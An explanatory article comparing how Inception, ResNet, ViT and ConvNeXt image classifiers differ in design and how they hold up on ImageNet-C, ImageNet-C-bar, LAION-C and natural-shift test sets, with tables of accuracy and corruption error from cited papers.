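# How ConvNeXt, ViT, ResNet and Inception image classifiers hold up under distribution shift, noise and adversarial attack

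## The four network designs and the terms of the comparison

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The best classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. Four families appear often in research on how these networks fail: Inception (2014), ResNet (2015), the Vision Transformer, or ViT (2020), and ConvNeXt (2022). All four do well on ordinary photographs but worse, by widely varying amounts, when a test picture is noisy or blurred, comes from a new source, shows its object shifted or turned, or contains small changes that an attacker computed to cause a mistake.

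Each network has a backbone, the main body that turns pixels into numerical features, and a final layer that turns those features into one score per label. The four families differ in their backbones. The published networks in these families also differ in size, training images, input resolution and training recipe. The recipe covers the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training images), augmentation (random alteration of those images) and regularisation (methods for reducing overfitting). Any of these differences can change a robustness score, so a comparison of families must first specify them.

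### ImageNet and clean accuracy

Most of the evidence is based on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). Researchers mostly report results on the validation images. Some classes are very similar, such as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*).

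Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring label. Older papers often report top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the five highest-scoring labels. They also tend to average a network's scores over many crops of each image, which makes the results look better. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, had a top-5 error of 10.07% with one crop per image and 7.89% with 144 crops.

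Some networks train on a larger dataset before ImageNet-1K, a step called pretraining. The usual choice is the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images in 21,841 classes, including the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) calls this collection ImageNet-22K, while *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) calls it ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt-B, a network with 89 million parameters (learned weights), reaches 83.8% clean accuracy on 224-pixel images without pretraining and 85.8% with it. Raising the resolution to 384 pixels for the last stage of training and for testing brings the pretrained network to 86.8%, three points higher than without pretraining at 224 pixels, with no change to the architecture.

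### Four ways to disturb a test image

Distribution shift, in the broad sense, is any difference between the images a network is trained on and those it is tested on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on sunny-day pictures that then has to work in the rain. Four narrower terms are more useful for measurement.

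A corruption degrades an existing image with an algorithm that uses no information about the network, such as one that adds random noise to every pixel of a test photograph. A natural shift uses new test images from another source or in another style, rather than altered ones. In ImageNet-Sketch, for example, the test images are drawings, so a network that learned zebras from photographs has to recognise a sketched zebra. A spatial distortion moves or reshapes the content of an image, for example by rotating a photograph by 15 degrees.

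An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a given network err. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that the network labels as something other than y, with no pixel value differing from the original by more than a budget ε (epsilon). On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A person can still see a school bus in an altered image that the network labels an ostrich. Random noise may be just as large, but it is not computed to exploit the network's weaknesses.

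### Inception: several filter sizes side by side

Inception and ResNet are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel. A filter with "stride 2" moves two pixels at a time and produces a grid half as wide as its input.

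GoogLeNet takes a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels. Its first layers, the stem, apply 7 by 7 filters with stride 2, then max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood), then 3 by 3 filters and more pooling. This produces a 28 by 28 grid with 192 channels. The first Inception module passes this grid through four parallel branches: 64 filters of 1 by 1, 128 of 3 by 3, 32 of 5 by 5, and a pooling branch with 32 outputs. The module stacks the results into 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels, so the next layer receives fine and coarse patterns together. After nine modules the grid is 7 by 7 with 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid, and the final layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 scores.

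Large filters take a lot of computation, so a layer of 1 by 1 filters compresses the 192 channels to 16 before the 5 by 5 filters are applied. This reduces the 5 by 5 branch from about 120 million multiply-adds, nearly as many as the 128 million in the whole finished module, to about 12 million. GoogLeNet as a whole uses 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image and has about 6.8 million parameters, counted by adding up the layers in the 2014 paper.

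In most papers, "Inception" means Inception-v3, a later and larger network than GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They split large filters into sequences of smaller ones that need less computation. Two 3 by 3 layers replace one 5 by 5 layer and save 28% of the computation. On mid-sized feature maps, a 1 by 7 filter followed by a 7 by 1 filter replaces a 7 by 7 filter. Inception-v3 had a single-crop top-1 error of 21.2%, compared with GoogLeNet's 29%, but the team scored it on 48,238 of the 50,000 validation images. On the full set, its error was about 0.2 points higher.

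Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so our 224-pixel example has to be enlarged or cropped again from the original photograph. Szegedy and colleagues trained versions for three input widths, adjusting the early layers to keep computation nearly constant. Accuracy was 75.2% at 79 pixels, 76.4% at 151 and 76.6% at 299. Higher resolution by itself seems to have helped little, at least on clean images. Ordinarily, though, more pixels also mean more computation, so a network with larger inputs has both advantages.

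### ResNet: adding the input back

Depth caused trouble before ResNet. He and colleagues found that a plain stack of 34 layers had a higher top-1 error than a similar stack of 18 (28.54% against 27.94%, with ten crops). The deeper stack also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Their remedy was to have each block of layers compute

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F is what its layers compute. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged. With these shortcuts the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network stayed almost where it was, at 27.88%.

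ResNet-50, the usual reference model, first reduces the 224-pixel image to a 56 by 56 grid with a 7 by 7 convolution of stride 2 and a max-pooling layer. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages of three, four, six and three. Each block reduces the number of channels with 1 by 1 filters, applies 3 by 3 filters, increases the number of channels again and adds the block's input to the result. Across the stages, the grid shrinks from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 positions a side, while the channels grow from 256 to 2,048. Batch normalisation follows every convolution and rescales each channel using statistics gathered over batches of training images. The non-linearity is ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero.

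*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues, 2016) adds the same shortcut to Inception. A 1 by 1 layer widens each module's output to match its input, and the network adds the two. Versions with more than 1,000 filters began producing only zeros early in training, which was fixed by multiplying the module's output by a factor between 0.1 and 0.3 before the addition. Inception-ResNet-v2 reached a top-1 error of 19.9%, against 20.0% for Inception-v4, which has similar computational requirements but no shortcuts. The shortcuts sped up training considerably but hardly changed the final accuracy. Inception-ResNet-v2 is hard to place in a comparison of families because it belongs to two of them.

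### ViT: 196 squares and self-attention

The Vision Transformer (ViT) takes its design from language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens. ViT makes its tokens by cutting the 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The same learned linear map turns each square's values into a vector, with 384 entries in the small model (ViT-S) and 768 in the base model (ViT-B). This first step, called a patchify stem, is equivalent to a convolution whose filter positions never overlap. The network then adds a code for each square's position, because the next operation ignores their order.

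That operation is self-attention. From every token i the network computes three vectors: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The weight that token i gives to token j is

w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

where the sum runs over all tokens m, and d is the length of a key. The new content of token i is the sum of all the values v(j), each multiplied by its weight w(i, j). A convolution filter has the same weights for every image once training ends, and it covers only a small neighbourhood. Attention weights depend on the picture, and a square in one corner can draw on a square in the opposite corner from the first block onwards.

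After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Both steps add their input to their output, as in ResNet. ViT uses GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU, and layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's features separately, without batch statistics. The array stays at 14 by 14 from the first block to the last. An extra token starts with no image content and accumulates a summary of the image, which the final layer uses to compute its scores.

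The number of token pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 38,416 pairs and a 384-pixel image gives 331,776. Smaller patches also increase the number of tokens, and the patch size is the number after the slash in names such as ViT-L/16. Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, about 307 and 305 million, but need about 15 and 61 billion operations per image, a fourfold difference.

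### ConvNeXt: a ResNet rebuilt with transformer choices

By 2021 transformers were beating ResNets on ImageNet. To test whether self-attention was the reason, Liu and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and added transformer design choices one at a time, leaving out attention. They trained every version on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels and averaged three runs of each. Only the first figure below comes from weights that others had published.

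| Cumulative change | Clean accuracy (%) | Multiply-adds (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, public PyTorch weights | 76.13 | 4.09 |
| Modern training recipe | 78.82 | 4.09 |
| Blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 3, 3, 9, 3 | 79.36 | 4.53 |
| Patchify stem, 4 by 4 pixels | 79.51 | 4.42 |
| Depthwise filters | 78.28 | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50 | 5.27 |
| Blocks wide in the middle instead of narrow | 80.64 | 4.64 |
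| Depthwise layer moved to the start of the block | 79.92 | 4.07 |
| Depthwise filters enlarged to 7 by 7 | 80.57 | 4.15 |
| GELU for ReLU | 80.62 | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.41 | 4.15 |
| LayerNorm for batch normalisation | 81.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid (ConvNeXt-T) | 81.97 | 4.49 |

The largest single gain, 2.7 of the 5.8 points, came before any change to the architecture. Each gain in the other rows depends on the changes made before it. Depthwise filters lowered accuracy, but they also nearly halved the computation, and the team used the savings to add channels. A depthwise filter works on one input channel instead of combining all of them, and the 1 by 1 layers mix the channels. With 96 channels in and out, a 7 by 7 depthwise layer has 4,704 weights, while an ordinary 7 by 7 layer would have 451,584,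 which is why ConvNeXt can use filters that wide.

In the finished ConvNeXt-T, the stem divides a 224-pixel image into non-overlapping 4 by 4 squares, producing a 56 by 56 grid with 96 channels. Each block in the first stage applies 7 by 7 depthwise filters and LayerNorm, widens the 96 channels to 384, applies GELU, narrows them back to 96 and adds the block's input. After eighteen blocks in four stages, the grid is 7 by 7 with 768 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid, and a final layer uses the averages to classify the image. Gupta and Passerone describe ConvNeXt as incorporating transformer-style self-attention, but it contains none.

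Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts in ViT's arrangement, with a constant 14 by 14 grid and matched parameters and computation. The two kinds of block performed almost equally on clean images. The small ConvNeXt scored 79.7% against ViT's 79.8%, the base version scored 82.0% against 81.8%, and the large versions of both scored 82.6%.

### The designs side by side

The table below lists the versions closest to one another in size, plus ViT-B, because so many studies use it. The accuracies are single-crop and come from models that were not pretrained.

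| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S/16; ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | under 25 | 25.6 | 22; 87 | 28.6 |
| Multiply-adds (billions) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.6; 17.6 | 4.5 |
| Usual input (pixels) | 299 × 299 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
| Stem | Overlapping 3 by 3 filters, pooling | Overlapping 7 by 7 filters, pooling | Separate 16 by 16 squares | Separate 4 by 4 squares |
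| Activation | ReLU | ReLU | GELU | GELU |
| Normalisation | Batch | Batch | Layer | Layer |
| Original training recipe | RMSProp, 100 epochs, label smoothing | SGD with momentum, up to about 120 epochs, random crops and flips | Pretraining on a larger dataset, then ImageNet-1K | AdamW, 300 epochs, heavy augmentation and regularisation |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 78.8 | 76.1 (first PyTorch weights) | 79.8; 81.8 (DeiT recipe) | 82.1 |

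RMSProp, SGD and AdamW are optimisers. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by softening the targets that the network learns to match. With 1,000 classes and the usual setting of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the correct label and 0.0001 for each wrong one. ConvNeXt's augmentation includes Mixup, which blends two training images; CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another; and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. Averaging the weights over the course of training also contributed to its 82.1% accuracy, but the team did not use it in the step-by-step experiment.

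Three relatives of these networks appear often in the evidence. DeiT is a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. Swin is a transformer that splits the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts attention to shifting windows of 7 by 7 tokens, and shrinks its token grid in stages, as a ResNet does. BiT is a set of ResNet variants, some several times wider than the original, that are usually pretrained on a dataset larger than ImageNet-1K.

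### "ResNet-50" names a shape

The name ResNet-50 specifies the number and arrangement of the layers but not the values of the weights. The first ResNet-50 weights distributed with PyTorch, a software library from which many researchers download their networks, had a clean accuracy of 76.13%. Liu and colleagues got 78.82% by training the same architecture on the same dataset with AdamW, 300 epochs and modern augmentation. The number of parameters, the amount of computation and the 224-pixel input were unchanged. The same training raised the accuracy of ResNet-200, a deeper member of the family, from 78.20% to 81.14%. ConvNeXt-T, at 81.97%, leads ResNet-50 by 5.8 points with the old weights and by 3.2 with the retrained ones.

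PyTorch has since published a second set of ResNet-50 weights from a newer training recipe, and BiT's narrowest model is another trained version of nearly the same architecture. A robustness score for "ResNet-50" therefore means little unless the reader knows which weights the researchers tested, especially since training recipes affect robustness as well as clean accuracy.

Gupta and Passerone tested ConvNeXt-XL, ViT-B/32, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 on images with distribution shifts, noise, spatial distortion and adversarial perturbations. The predictions of all four models changed markedly, which is good evidence that every family can fail. The results can't be used to rank the families, however, because the models also differed in size and training data. ConvNeXt-XL has 350 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet-22K, while Inception-v3 has fewer than 25 million and was trained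 on ImageNet-1K.

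## Image corruptions such as noise, blur and compression

ImageNet-C is the standard test of corruption robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 corruption algorithms, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The resulting 3.75 million test images range from barely visible damage to nearly total damage.

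Three of the algorithms add noise: Gaussian noise, as in pictures taken in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks. Four blur the image, imitating an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera or a rapid zoom. The weather group adds snow, frost or fog. The digital group changes the brightness or contrast, stretches small regions of the image (elastic distortion), pixelates the image or applies heavy JPEG compression. Some researchers count brightness as weather instead. Many of the algorithms are partly random, so the fog, for example, varies between photographs.

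### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) for corruption c is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the top-1 error at severity s and both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs.

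AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities. ResNet-50, trained with the original recipe, has a clean error of 23.9% and a CE of 80% for this noise, so it misclassifies about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of the noisy images. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7%.

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on every kind of image. Relative CE counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

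Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The relative CE is the ratio of these increases, 104%, so by this measure ResNet-50 is slightly less robust to Gaussian noise than AlexNet. Its relative mCE, the average over the 15 corruptions, is 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50's better mCE came mostly from its better clean accuracy.

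### Noise, blur, weather and digital damage

The table gives Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures for each corruption. The ResNet-50 errors follow from multiplying its CE by AlexNet's error.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%, approx.) | ResNet-50 CE (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
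| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
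| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

The corruption group that harms ResNet-50 most depends on the metric. Noise causes the highest raw error (74% on average), followed by blur (65%), weather (61%) and digital corruptions (50%). Relative CE is highest for blur (110%), followed by digital corruptions (108%), noise (106%) and weather (92%). Elastic distortion and JPEG compression cause relatively little raw error, but their relative CE is high because AlexNet, the baseline, loses so little accuracy to them.

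Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruptions unequal weight in mCE. One extra point of error on brightness raises the brightness CE by 1.8 points, while one extra point on impulse noise raises the impulse noise CE by only 1.1.

The networks' ranking also changes with the type of corruption. VGG-19, an older plain stack of convolutions, has an mCE of 81.6% with batch normalisation, compared with 84.7% for ResNet-18. It has lower error than ResNet-18 on every kind of noise and weather, but higher error on glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation. Without batch normalisation, VGG-19 does slightly worse than AlexNet on pixelation, even though its error on clean images is 16 points lower.

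The main published tables for ConvNeXt and ViT give only the average, so this kind of comparison isn't possible on ImageNet-C. A test by Tu and colleagues, cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), hints that it would matter. They tested 84 CLIP models, which learn by matching images to their captions, and found that the design of the image backbone strongly affected the models' sensitivity to blur.

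### The families on ImageNet-C

Liu and colleagues tested their ConvNeXts on ImageNet-C without extra training for robustness. The networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K use 384-pixel images, and the others use 224-pixel images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | None | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | None | 81.2 | 62.0 |
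| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | None | 82.1 | 53.2 |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | None | 83.4 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | None | 83.8 | 46.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | ImageNet-21K | 86.8 | 43.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 350.2 | ImageNet-21K | 87.8 | 38.8 |

ConvNeXt-T has an mCE 23.5 points lower than ResNet-50's, but it was trained with a modern recipe and this ResNet-50 with an old one. The comparison with Swin is fairer, since the two have similar sizes and training recipes and use the same data and resolution. ConvNeXt's mCE is 8.8 points lower than Swin's at the small size and 7.6 points lower at the larger one, which is good evidence that a network can do well on ImageNet-C without self-attention. However, RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness, does better than ConvNeXt at a similar size, with an mCE of 49.4% and 23.3 million parameters.

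In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested many published networks with the same code and the same AlexNet baseline. Their tables list size and pretraining data, but readers have to infer resolution and training recipe from the clean accuracy. This makes it hard to tell how much of ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet comes from the recipe.

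| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | None | 80.1 | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 | None | 81.9 | 56.7 | 76.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | None | 81.9 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| BiT-50 | 25.6 | ImageNet-21K | 73.6 | 70.6 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | ImageNet-21K | 78.0 | 61.8 | 77.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | LAION-2B and ImageNet-12K | 85.8 | 46.0 | 64.2 |
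| Swin-B | 87.8 | ImageNet-21K | 84.7 | 44.7 | 58.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 47.1 | 69.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304.2 | ImageNet-21K | 84.4 | 39.7 | 46.9 |

This ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 80.1% shows that its weights come from a newer training recipe. Its mCE of 68.0% is 12.5 points higher than ConvNeXt-T's, about half the gap that Liu and colleagues' table suggests. ResNet-101 closes nearly all of the remaining gap, but with over 50% more parameters. The recipe can also reverse the order of two designs. ResNeXt-50, a ResNet variant with grouped filters, had an mCE 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50's in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests but 1.8 points higher in Wang and colleagues' tests. To isolate the effect of the blocks, researchers have to train both networks the same way, as in the matched experiment with DeiT-S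 and ResNet-50.

ViT's results vary even more. The two ViT-B/16 networks in the table have the same architecture and size, yet their mCEs differ by almost 16 points. ImageNet-21K pretraining alone can't explain the worse result, because other ViT-B/16 weights with the same pretraining reach 85.5% clean accuracy. With the better weights, ViT-B/16 roughly matches ConvNeXt-B. Among the larger networks, ViT-L/16 beats ConvNeXt-L by more than seven points despite its lower clean accuracy, but it has about 50% more parameters. Swin-B does worse than ConvNeXt-B without pretraining but better with it.

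Resolution may also explain why Liu and colleagues report an mCE of 40.2% for ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21K pretraining, while Wang and colleagues report 47.1% for what looks like the same network. Liu and colleagues used the 384-pixel version, but the clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' survey is close to that of the 224-pixel version. The testing code may account for some of the difference too, since the two papers' results for ConvNeXt-T differ by two points.

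Relative mCE has its own weakness, because it can favor models with low clean accuracy, which have less accuracy to lose when images are corrupted. This partly explains why BiT-50 has a much better relative mCE than ResNet-50 despite having a worse mCE.

Wang and colleagues argue that increasing model size stops helping much beyond about 100 million parameters. ConvNeXt roughly fits that pattern. In Liu and colleagues' table, the pretrained network's mCE falls by only 4.3 points as it grows from 89 to 350 million parameters. The gain from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 is too large to fit, although the weak ViT-B/16 weights exaggerate it. A newer result also suggests that size matters less than design and training. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports ImageNet-C scores of 42.5 for a convolutional network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, which combines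 convolution and attention and has 99 million parameters.

A network with a low mCE can still have a high calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured this error on ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-101 make almost the same number of mistakes, but ConvNeXt-T's calibration error is 1.35 times AlexNet's, while ResNet-101's is 0.92 times.

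### Inception and the problem of mixed metrics

Of the four families, Inception has the least evidence on image corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a version of ImageNet-C at Inception's larger input size, but their results include no Inception network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, included Inception networks in a testbed of 204 ImageNet models. But they report plain accuracy averaged over the severities of 38 corruption settings, some of which are not in ImageNet-C.

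*uTHCD-C* (2026) tests GoogLeNet, the original Inception network, alongside ConvNeXt on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters. Lower scores are better, and the baseline, a plain convolutional network called VGG16-BN, has a score of 1.00. ConvNeXt scores 0.75, Swin 0.83 and GoogLeNet 0.98. GoogLeNet's score has a standard deviation of 0.16 over five splits of the data, so it is hard to distinguish from the baseline. I would not infer much about photographs from a test on handwriting, but the newer designs scored better, as their ages would suggest.

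An mCE of 0.75 on that scale can't be compared with an mCE of 75% on ImageNet-C, because the images, corruptions and baseline are all different. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses another baseline, CLIP's ViT-L/14. Average accuracy can't be converted into mCE either, unless the researchers publish the error for each corruption separately.

### Training images that resemble the test

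Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and they supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. They allow training on other distortions, so a network can be trained within the rules on distortions similar to those in the test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some augmentations worked on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions.

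Networks trained on corrupted images tend to become robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. Taori and colleagues found this, with some exceptions, when they trained several ResNet-50s for 120 epochs on images with selected ImageNet-C corruptions, picking a corruption and severity at random for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to give the same answer with and without uniform noise, but its mCE got worse at every setting they tried, and it did not improve even on the other kinds of noise. Removing noise from the test images before classification also raised mCE, from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter erased fine detail from images that had no noise. Broader changes to the training images do help. Adding versions of the photographs in the style of paintings lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3%.

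ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has compression damage. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions both from the stored files and with the corruptions computed in memory, and found that the compression changed the scores.

ImageNet-C-bar tests for this kind of overfitting. It has ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C, including several unusual noise patterns, checkerboards, sparkles and the rippling light seen at the bottom of a pool. The test matters for ConvNeXt because its training recipe uses RandAugment, whose random edits include changes in brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions.

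ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet-50 is about as large on C-bar as on ImageNet-C. If this lead came mainly from familiarity with the ImageNet-C corruptions, it should have shrunk on C-bar. Liu and colleagues report a C-bar error of 57.7% for ResNet-50 and 40.0% for ConvNeXt-T, a reduction of 31%, and ConvNeXt-T's mCE on ImageNet-C is also 31% lower. Wang and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 uses the newer training recipe, find a reduction of 19% on C-bar and 18% on ImageNet-C. They divide C-bar errors by AlexNet's, so their C-bar scores of 68.7% and 55.9% aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures.

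### LAION-C

Pretraining on web images creates a larger version of the same problem. ImageNet-C tested how networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs handled unfamiliar corruptions. LAION, a collection of captioned web images, contains many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched it for terms related to the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar images. A LAION-trained network may therefore score well on ImageNet-C more because it saw similar corruptions in training than because it can handle unfamiliar ones.

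Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions that are rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of similar colour.
- Glitch shifts strips of the image and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
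- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid.

Each LAION-C distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test as the models. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time. As one check that the distortions are unfamiliar, the team used features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B to measure how far each dataset is from LAION. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

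The overall score below is the average accuracy over all six distortions. Clean accuracy is measured on the usual 1,000 classes. Every network's final training was on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Pretraining | Input (pixels) | Clean (%) | LAION-C overall (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | None | Not stated | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
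| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 224 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B, ImageNet-12K | 384 | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B, ImageNet-12K | 384 | 87.6 | 42.3 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 54.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION-2B | Not stated | 88.6 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 71.8 | 77.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million web images, ImageNet-12K | 224 | 88.3 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 |
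| Average person | – | – | – | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 |

ResNet-50 does badly on LAION-C, and its newer training recipe doesn't seem to fix this. A wide ResNet-101 with the original PyTorch weights has lower clean accuracy, at 78.8%, but scores slightly higher on LAION-C, at 21.4%. None of the ResNets in the test were pretrained, so the gap between them and the other families is partly due to a difference in data.

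Whether ConvNeXt or ViT does better depends on which networks are compared. ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B/32, which has the same pretraining data and resolution, but loses to ViT-B/16, which was not trained on LAION. Among the top models, ViT-L/14 leads ConvNeXt-XXL by three points, but the lead comes entirely from the luminance checkerboard. ConvNeXt-XXL averages 50.2% on the other five distortions and ViT-L/14 averages 49.7%. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that self-attention and separate patches help a ViT cope with light and dark regions.

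The accuracy figures for geometric shapes and stickers need some caution. For ViT-H/14, the largest ViT in the test, the main results give 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but the paper's breakdown by intensity averages to about 12% and 45% for the same network before any fine-tuning. The two sets of figures can't both be right, and the overall scores depend on them.

Accuracy also falls steeply as the distortions get stronger, which the average hides. On the vertical-lines distortion, ViT-H/14 falls from 79.9% at the mildest setting to 19.4% at the strongest. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy at the strongest setting rose to 90.0%. The lines had evidently left enough information to identify the object, but the network could use it only after training on that distortion.

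## New photographs, drawings and filtered test sets

Robustness to corruption is a poor guide to robustness to natural shifts, where the test images are new rather than altered. Among the networks in their testbed that had robustness training or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between gains on corrupted images and gains on a new set of photographs.

### Five test sets

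Most of the evidence comes from five sets of images labelled with ImageNet classes.

| Test set | Classes shared with ImageNet-1K | How researchers collected it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | Repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure | As little as possible |
| ObjectNet | 113 | Had people photograph household objects in their homes | Background, viewpoint and rotation |
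| ImageNet-R | 200 | Gathered paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | Style and texture |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Gathered 50 black-and-white sketches per class | Colour, texture and shading |
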